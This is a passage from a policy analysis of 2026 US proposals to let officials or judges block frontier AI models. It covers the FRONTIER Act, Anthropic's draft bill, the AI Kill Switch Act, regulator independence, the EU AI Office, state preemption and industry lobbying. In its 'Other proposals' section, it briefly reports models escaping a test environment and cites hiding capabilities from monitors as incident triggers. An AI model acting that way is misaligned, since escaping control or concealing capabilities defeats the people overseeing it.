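The most serious weakness is that no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A Secretary could take a critic's model off the market for six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill makes an exception for claims that Section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution, but a claim that a particular order was retaliation for speech does not obviously fit it. The Secretary can also appoint the officer who conducts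 the hearing. And because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions, the public might learn of a provisional order only if the developer announced it.

The Secretary could also easily avoid the requirement for technical evidence. The Secretary must attach a technical assessment to a finding only if the department has published methods for making one, and Section 8 does not require it to publish any. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would hold most of the expertise, but the Under Secretary cannot veto an order.

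Repeated renewal is an old problem with emergency powers. Congress had allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days, but the SEC suspended trading in one company's shares for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not extend a suspension by issuing new orders based on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for provisional orders, but the Secretary can renew a final order on the same facts by finding that the risk still exists.

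The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that several states limited their governors' emergency powers only after the COVID-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Congress could write a similar limit into the bill now by requiring its own approval for a second renewal.

Section 8 does even less to stop a Secretary from protecting a friend. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the Secretary does not have to act on a warning, and only the evaluators of the roughly five largest developers must send one. State attorneys general could ask to receive these warnings, so a refusal to act would not be completely hidden, but they could not force the Secretary to issue an order. Congress could at least require the Secretary to explain in writing any decision not to act on a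 warning.

### Anthropic's draft and the reaction to it

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would let a court decide whether to block a model. Politico published the leaked text in October 2026. According to Business Today, Commerce officials could not shut a model down themselves, even if they found that it posed an imminent risk. They would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend it, and no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend it independently. The bill sets the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer causes: a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

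According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to the judge, separate from anything an independent evaluator had reported. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

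Safety advocates reacted fiercely. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Dean Ball's co-author, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model (C in the calculation above) but not the harm from leaving it on sale (L). The omission may matter less than Calvin fears, since a judge who has just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths is unlikely to forget it when considering the company's losses.

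Calvin's objection about the states is stronger. State courts can now order a company to stop doing something that endangers the public. Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could do that, and it would have to meet the draft's high standard. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

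Mowshowitz infers from this that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Hashim similarly sees the proposal as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. Even if Anthropic has good reason to fear this government, the law it proposes could still protect the company better than it protects the public.

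Charlie Bullock was kinder, crediting Anthropic with a "pretty reasonable" bill of a kind no other frontier laboratory had offered. He preferred it to the FRONTIER Act because auditors would work with developers continuously and have better access to information. But he criticised it for not requiring auditors to hold a government licence, since they would compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. He also thought a bill proposed in October should go further than one introduced in July, because political support for safety rules had grown in between.

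An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the company's June framework and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. But the draft's blocking power is weaker than the framework's, which would have let a provisional order take effect before a judge ruled. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic had also said in June that Congress should not displace state laws without a federal law at least as strong as its framework.

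Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino of Anthropic suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms, but he did not promise to let officials act before a judge had ruled.

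### Other proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers to stay able to shut down their models, and would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary could act only after an incident. Incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Some incidents would qualify without any damage, such as a model hiding a capability from its monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

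This trigger would be too late and too broad. The Secretary could not act on tests showing that a model can design a pathogen. Yet almost every AI agent sometimes pursues a goal that nobody intended, so an official who disliked a developer could probably find a qualifying incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion applied to the escape that prompted the bill, although the models had left their controlled environment.

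In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that the government might also get the power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not yet decided how much power the government would have.

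A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, requiring federal approval before the release of any advanced model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Other proposals give officials less power. Under the federal framework that OpenAI published in June, the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes. The SAFE AI Act, the House draft on liability, relies on lawsuits. Lawsuits give a politically motivated official little power to misuse, but they usually come after the harm, and damages would not undo an engineered pandemic.

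The Center for American Progress proposes conditions for a blocking power but not a full bill. One condition, a possible congressional override, would be weaker than it sounds. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the national emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Restrictions that lapse unless Congress approves them would avoid this problem.

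The table compares these designs with the export order of June 2026. It omits the Senate bill, whose main terms were unsettled.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review | Expiry | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Export rules | Commerce Secretary | Immediate | Possible lawsuit | None | No duty to publish |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Immediate | Department hearing, then a court once the order is final | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Congress sees every order, the public only final ones |
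| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of similar size from a shorter list of causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | After the judge rules | A judge decides first, without deference | As the court's order provides | Court record, which a judge can partly seal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Immediate | Appeal to the Secretary within 48 hours, or to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | None | Report to Congress, with company information exempt from disclosure |
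| Center for American Progress | Risk to national security | Executive branch | Not specified | Courts and perhaps Congress | Temporary | Mandatory disclosure |

Any of these bills would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would therefore take up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might win that much support.

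### June 2026 under the two main designs

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for up to 18 days in June after Amazon reported a jailbreak. He could probably have done much the same under the FRONTIER Act. He would have needed only a preliminary determination, and the claim that the jailbroken model worked like a cyber weapon would have supported one. His order could have taken effect on the evening of 12 June if he had explained why there was no time for notice.

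Anthropic's main defence would have been that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Act covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic would have argued that anybody could get it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. But the Act exempts public information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so the government could have replied that help from a rival's model does not count. Congress ought to settle this point, because otherwise an official could block one company's model for an ability that its competitors are selling.

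Anthropic would still have been better off than under the export order. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, any fix that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June, and Anthropic could have obtained the evidence for a hearing. A published list of conditions would also have made it harder to bring other matters into the talks, such as the computing power for government testing that Anthropic promised when the controls ended.

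But if events had otherwise gone the same way under the Act, a provisional order would have ended before any court could review it. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 15 June, Lutnick would have had until 15 July to decide, and the order could have lasted until 27 July. The real controls ended on 30 June.

Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Lutnick tried to persuade a judge. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence at the time. A judge who did not defer to the government would probably have refused to suspend the model, unless officials had much stronger evidence than has become public. Refusing would have been right if Anthropic's later tests were sound. But if the jailbreak was as dangerous as the government believed, anyone who discovered it could have kept using it until the judge ruled.

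Both outcomes assume that Lutnick would have used the new power instead of sending the same export letter. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent such letters by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, so Anthropic would have had to convince a court that the real ground was imminent catastrophic risk. A customer such as Legion, which sued over the actual order, could not sue under this clause.

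Cimino says Anthropic's draft would also leave export controls in place, so it is unclear how far its ban on action by other officials would reach. This loophole matters because officials expect to use the controls again. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and is now vice chair of a White House AI task force, has said the government will probably impose them on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The Center for American Progress's proposal avoids the loophole by applying its conditions "regardless of the authority used". Congress could do the same for any order that in effect takes a model away from American users.

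Neither bill would have changed much for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to delay it. The FRONTIER Act's ban on other ways of restricting models might cover a request backed by a threat, but OpenAI would have had to sue officials whose goodwill it needed. Requiring every such request to be reported to Congress would be more useful, because it would not depend on a company's willingness to complain.

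### How judges would treat a blocking order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the court would decide whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given a rational explanation, not whether the Secretary was right. A court applying this standard can still reject a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived.

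Judges are more reluctant to question the government's stated reasons when it invokes national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims, because the government had given a plausible security reason. When the Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025, it gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about what China might do. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's stated worry about the company's restrictions. That court would also hear appeals over emergency orders, and it would probably uphold one with a plausible technical finding even if the Secretary had publicly insulted the developer.

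Anthropic's phrase "without deference" is meant for this situation, and Congress can tell courts to review a decision afresh. Few judges could decide for themselves whether a jailbreak makes a model dangerous, but federal judges may appoint their own experts, and a licensed evaluator with no ties to the developer could serve as one. The statute could also let judges defer to a test result that a second team has reproduced, but not to a prediction that rests on the official's word.

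A compromise between the two bills would let the Secretary act at once but require a judge's approval within 14 days. The judge could decide whether the risk exceeded a stated level, such as 5%, considering the harm from blocking a safe model and from allowing a dangerous one. Federal restraining orders issued without notice to the other side also normally expire after 14 days. In the calculation above, an unjustified two-week order costs less than $8 million, while 45 days under the FRONTIER Act would cost $25 million.

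Secret evidence would complicate any hearing, because judges can read classified documents in private but the developer cannot answer evidence it hasn't seen. The D.C. Circuit set a minimum standard in a 2014 case about Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not have to reveal anything classified. In the TikTok case, the government offered the Supreme Court classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see. The Court declined to consider it and decided the case on the public record.

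The FRONTIER Act entitles a developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied" and makes no exception for classified information. No administration would hand over intelligence reports on those terms. The Secretary would probably claim to have relied only on unclassified material, or ask a court to read an exception into the Act. It would be better for Congress to write the exception itself, with a right to an unclassified summary and access to the classified material for lawyers who hold security clearances.

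Even then, some companies would be at a disadvantage. Anthropic has had a top secret facility clearance, so some of its own engineers might be able to examine the evidence and explain what was wrong with it. A start-up without cleared staff would have to rely on an outside lawyer who could not discuss the details with the people who built the model. The judge's own expert, with a clearance and access to both the evidence and the model, could partly make up for that disadvantage.

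## Keeping the regulator independent of politicians and industry

Judges can review what a regulator does but can do little when an official chooses to ignore a warning. So it matters who holds the office, who can fire them and who might employ them afterwards. For most of the last century, Congress dealt with this by making some regulators partly independent of the president.

### What independence is meant to prevent

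The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, was the model for independent regulators. It has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms. The law let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Having several members makes it harder for one person to settle a grudge, and a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent. Staggered terms stop a new president from replacing everybody at once. The limit on removal protects a commissioner who refuses an order. Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, had no such protection in 1971, when President Nixon telephoned him and told him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. A few months later, a company that ITT owned pledged money for the Republican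 convention. Nixon said he had acted on policy grounds, which may be true, but he could have fired Kleindienst immediately for refusing.

Some agencies also have their own source of money, so that legislators cannot cut their funding for annoying a donor. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. Separate funding does not protect an agency whose own head wants to shrink it. In February 2025, Trump's acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the time being.

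An agency that is independent of politicians can also become closer to the industry it regulates. Congress created the first modern independent agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to control railway prices. The commission ended up setting rates that protected railways and trucking companies from competition, until Congress loosened the system around 1980.

### Evidence from other industries

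The economists Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) studied telephone regulation in the 15 countries then in the European Union. New phone companies had to pay the old national operator to connect their calls, and regulators oversaw the price. Many governments still owned part of the old operator, so they gained from a high price. Between 1997 and 2003, prices were higher where the government owned more of the operator, but less so where the regulator was more independent. Countries that chose independent regulators may have differed in other ways, such as having less corrupt governments. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that independence reduces favouritism towards a company that the government partly owns.

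American studies are less encouraging about pressure from industry. Maria Correia (2014) studied the SEC, whose five commissioners serve fixed terms, and found that companies with stronger political connections, measured by donations and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Thomas Lambert (2019) found that bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied, although those banks were riskier than others.

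Congress can also influence independent agencies. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983) showed that the FTC's choice of cases followed the preferences of the congressional subcommittees that oversaw it. Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao (2020) found that companies got better results in merger reviews when their local member of Congress sat on a committee overseeing antitrust. An independent AI regulator would probably resist pressure from a president better than a cabinet department would, but developers could still influence it through Congress.

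### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He also removed Democrats from agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

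Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercised it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners.

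Roberts argued that independence has never taken politics out of regulation, because officials whom the president cannot fire often become more subservient to Congress. Weingast and Moran's study of the FTC supports him on this. Roberts also argued that the president answers to voters for what officials do. That check is weak for a frontier AI regulator, since voters cannot punish a president for favours they never hear about, and a president in a second term will not face them again.

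A federal AI regulator would write binding rules, license evaluators and perhaps block models, so Congress almost certainly cannot protect its head from dismissal. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Fed kept its protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic. An AI regulator would have no similar history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes *Cook* as a narrow ruling that the administration should have let the Fed official argue her case before firing her.

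The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and included no explicit exception for the rules that protect them. Other precedents still do. If the Court overturned those too, a president could fire the government scientist who reported that a friend's AI model was dangerous, as well as the official who received the report.

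### What Congress can still do

Congress still sets the rules for how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes. If a five-member board needed four votes to keep a model off the market and the president's party held three seats, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree.

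But the president could fire the two opposition members, as Trump did at the FTC. The remaining three could then never reach four votes, so the board could not block anything. This would protect every developer, including a company the president disliked and a friend with a dangerous model. A high voting threshold therefore suits long restrictions better than emergency ones. One official could be allowed to act for 14 days, with the board's votes required for anything longer.

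Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. The Supreme Court left open whether the president must be able to fire the head of a body that exercises no executive power, and a body that only tested models and published the results might fit that description. Congress could even place it in the legislative branch alongside the GAO, its audit office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that the GAO's head may not execute laws because Congress holds that removal power. A testing body set up the same way could therefore warn the public about a model but not order its withdrawal.

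Such a body would depend on Congress for its survival. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific questions, under a board split equally between the two parties. A new Republican majority ended the office's funding in 1995.

Any new power over AI that Congress gives a president would also be hard to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill to take power away from an agency, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to enact it. If the power expired after a set period, the president would instead need Congress to renew it. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before the FRONTIER Act, would have ended its audit and transparency duties after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*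 (2026). It would be better to let only the blocking power expire. Officials would have little opportunity to abuse the testing and reporting duties, and the public would lose their benefits if Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

### Who would run the regulator

The U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act creates the office of Under Secretary for AI Security in one line of its definitions, which provides only that the Commerce Secretary appoints the official. All the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The bill also gives the office no budget and no special authority to hire experts. The June draft would instead have had the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, and would have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework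 that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

Underfunding could itself lead to favouritism. An office with ten experts cannot examine every report developers submit, so somebody has to choose which ones to read. Low government salaries would also make its staff more dependent on future jobs at the companies they oversee.

The revision that Trahan outlined in November would put an assistant secretary confirmed by the Senate in charge of the work. Senators could question nominees in public about their investments and contacts with developers. From January, Trump would need some votes from the Senate's new Democratic majority to get a nominee confirmed. He could probably get around this for a while, because federal law lets a president fill many vacancies with acting officials for 210 days or more.

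Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, released a framework in October that would rely on an existing body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write safety standards for catastrophic risks, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check before a release whether developers had met the standards. The article does not identify an official who would act against a developer that failed. NIST has a good technical reputation, partly because most of its standards are voluntary and few companies have had reason to lobby against them. It might lose some of that reputation if its standards decided whether a company could sell its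 newest model.

| Proposal | Who does the main work | Who appoints them | Who could dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary for AI Security | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, and perhaps the president directly |
| Trahan's revision | Assistant secretary | President, with Senate approval | President |
| June draft | Director of CAISI | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, and perhaps the president directly |
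| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with outside testers and auditors | President, with Senate approval, for NIST's director | President, for NIST's director |

The president can control all of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a president who wanted to remove the under secretary could at least order the Commerce Secretary to do it, and fire the Secretary for refusing. *Slaughter* left open whether the president could remove the under secretary directly. Senate confirmation would improve the choice of official but would not protect that official from removal. It would even make removal more direct, since the president could normally dismiss an assistant secretary whom the president had appointed without going through the Secretary.

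Congress can make it politically harder for a president to dismiss an official without forbidding it. It could require the president to send Congress written reasons within a few days. It could also make the official's pending decisions and test results public if the official left in the middle of a case, so that a president could not keep them secret by firing the official.

### The European Union's AI Office

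The European Union's AI regulator, the AI Office, is also part of a political executive. It belongs to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. National governments nominate the 27 commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them. The Office's staff are career officials who are hard to fire, but the commissioners make the important decisions.

The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the European market, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the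 company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine in the first four months would have been surprising. The Commission opened its first formal case under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, against Elon Musk's platform X in December 2023, and took two years to impose a €120 million fine. Models already on sale in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. It will probably be several years before anyone can judge from decided cases whether the AI Office treats companies equally.

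American officials already accuse the EU of bias. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against "overseas extortion" of American companies through foreign fines and digital taxes. That September he threatened trade penalties after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. In December his trade representative named European companies that might face retaliation, including the French AI developer Mistral.

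Most of the companies under the EU's rules for the strongest models are American, but this doesn't show whether the rules are biased, because most of the companies that build such models are American too. A better test would compare how the Office treats Mistral and an American developer after similar violations. The merger study described earlier found no sign that the Commission was harder on foreign buyers.

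American pressure may have a larger effect in the other direction, by making the Commission more lenient toward American companies. Press reports in September 2025 said that the EU's trade commissioner had held up the Google fine because of tariff talks with Washington. The Commission announced the fine a few days later, but a regulator in the same institution as trade negotiators may still be tempted to go easy on a company whose government can retaliate. European developers, whose governments have less power to threaten the Commission, would not get the same favour.

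The Office also has some discretion over which companies it watches. Developers can show that they comply with the law by signing a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission has said that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. That is sensible if these companies have given the Commission less information, but it could also become a penalty for refusing to sign a voluntary code.

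### States as a counterweight

The EU has one regulator for the strongest models. In the United States, states have begun to regulate them too, which gives the public some protection if the federal regulator falls under a developer's influence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's attorney general seek penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

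Having several regulators makes it more likely that one will act against a dangerous model, but also more likely that one will harass an unpopular company. If four regulators oversee a developer, and each independently has a 30% chance of being too friendly to it, the chance that all four are too friendly is only 0.8%. But if each independently has a 30% chance of being hostile to the developer, the chance that at least one is hostile is 76%. In reality the chances are not independent, because the same companies lobby everywhere and parties coordinate across states, but both effects remain.

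State officials do sometimes act for political reasons. In October 2024 members of California's Coastal Commission complained about Musk's political statements before voting against more launches by his rocket company, SpaceX. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Most state attorneys general are elected, and many later run for governor, so a fight with a famous company can help their careers.

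Some powers are safer to give to every state than others. If a hostile attorney general demands a safety report, the developer has to spend some money and time, and a judge can reject a lawsuit without merit. If each of the 50 states could block a model on its own, the most hostile one could do much more damage. It therefore makes sense to let states require disclosure, receive incident reports and sue, but to let only the federal government issue emergency orders without a judge's approval.

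The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. State attorneys general who ask to receive federal reports could sue developers for breaking the Act's duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured developer could file its own case first, pursue it slowly and settle cheaply. Congress could close this gap by letting the state resume its case after a fixed period, such as six months, and object to a settlement in court.

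### Executive pressure on state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own AI purchases, as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports.

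An order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law harder for a state to keep. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 1 July, two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's original one. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. Trump had fired the FTC's Democratic commissioners, so none remained to publish a dissent.

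The White House also opposed a Republican bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill.

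These episodes show that states can check the federal government only if they can afford to resist it. A statute could help by barring federal agencies from withholding unrelated grants because of a state's AI laws.

### Federal rules as a floor or a ceiling

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. The FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" would spare duties that California and New York had already enacted. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchases.

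The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary, argues that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state rules with one statute. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, warns that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult.

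His association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association's economist assumed would follow. In the same analysis, the association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of these concern frontier models. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against rules for ordinary AI products, which small companies sell everywhere, than against safety rules that cover perhaps a dozen rich developers.

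State frontier laws have also been fairly mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. This weakens the claim that states impose extreme burdens, but also suggests that industry can influence states too.

States' power to regulate AI has had broad political support. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Obernolte-Trahan draft proposes a three-year freeze, a period that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, calls "a lifetime in AI". In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed that freeze.

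Trahan's November revision would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. Somebody would then have to decide which laws are more protective. A state law requiring developers to publish their full test results, for example, would give the public more information but might also show criminals how to get past a model's safeguards. If the Commerce Department decided, an administration could strike down the laws of hostile states and keep those of friendly ones, so courts would be a better choice.

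*Slaughter* strengthens the case for making federal rules a floor rather than a ceiling. When Congress could still create an independent commission, it might reasonably have made that commission the only regulator. A regulator whom the president can fire at any time is more likely to neglect violations by the president's friends, and under a ceiling nobody else could demand the audits or incident reports it failed to require.

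### Money from the industry

AI companies can also influence who wins elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single, light set of national rules, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The New York Times reported that month that Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. All these figures date from before the main campaign season.

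Companies spend less on direct lobbying. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million in 2025 on lobbying for all its business, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around $3 million.

Gifts to sitting politicians raise a more direct worry about favouritism. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group, in September 2025, according to its filings with the Federal Election Commission. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Anthropic's leaders gave Trump nothing comparable, and in February 2026 the administration blacklisted the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

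The money did not necessarily cause the difference. OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful uses that Anthropic had refused, which would explain the Pentagon's choice of supplier even without any donation. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, despite Brockman's gift. But the tariff study described earlier found that donations affected decisions when officials had enough freedom in making them. No court or inspector has examined whether donations affected any decision about AI models.

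The Commerce Department, which would house the regulator under most of these proposals, already faces questions about political and industry influence over its chip decisions. According to Lau and colleagues, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Huang resigned over a personal scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and they did. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have not published a finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would choose the under secretary and make the final decision on emergency orders.

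Industry spending does not always decide the outcome. The industry failed to get the freeze it wanted on state laws through the Senate, and Connecticut's governor signed an AI law in 2026 although Schruers's association had asked for a veto. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

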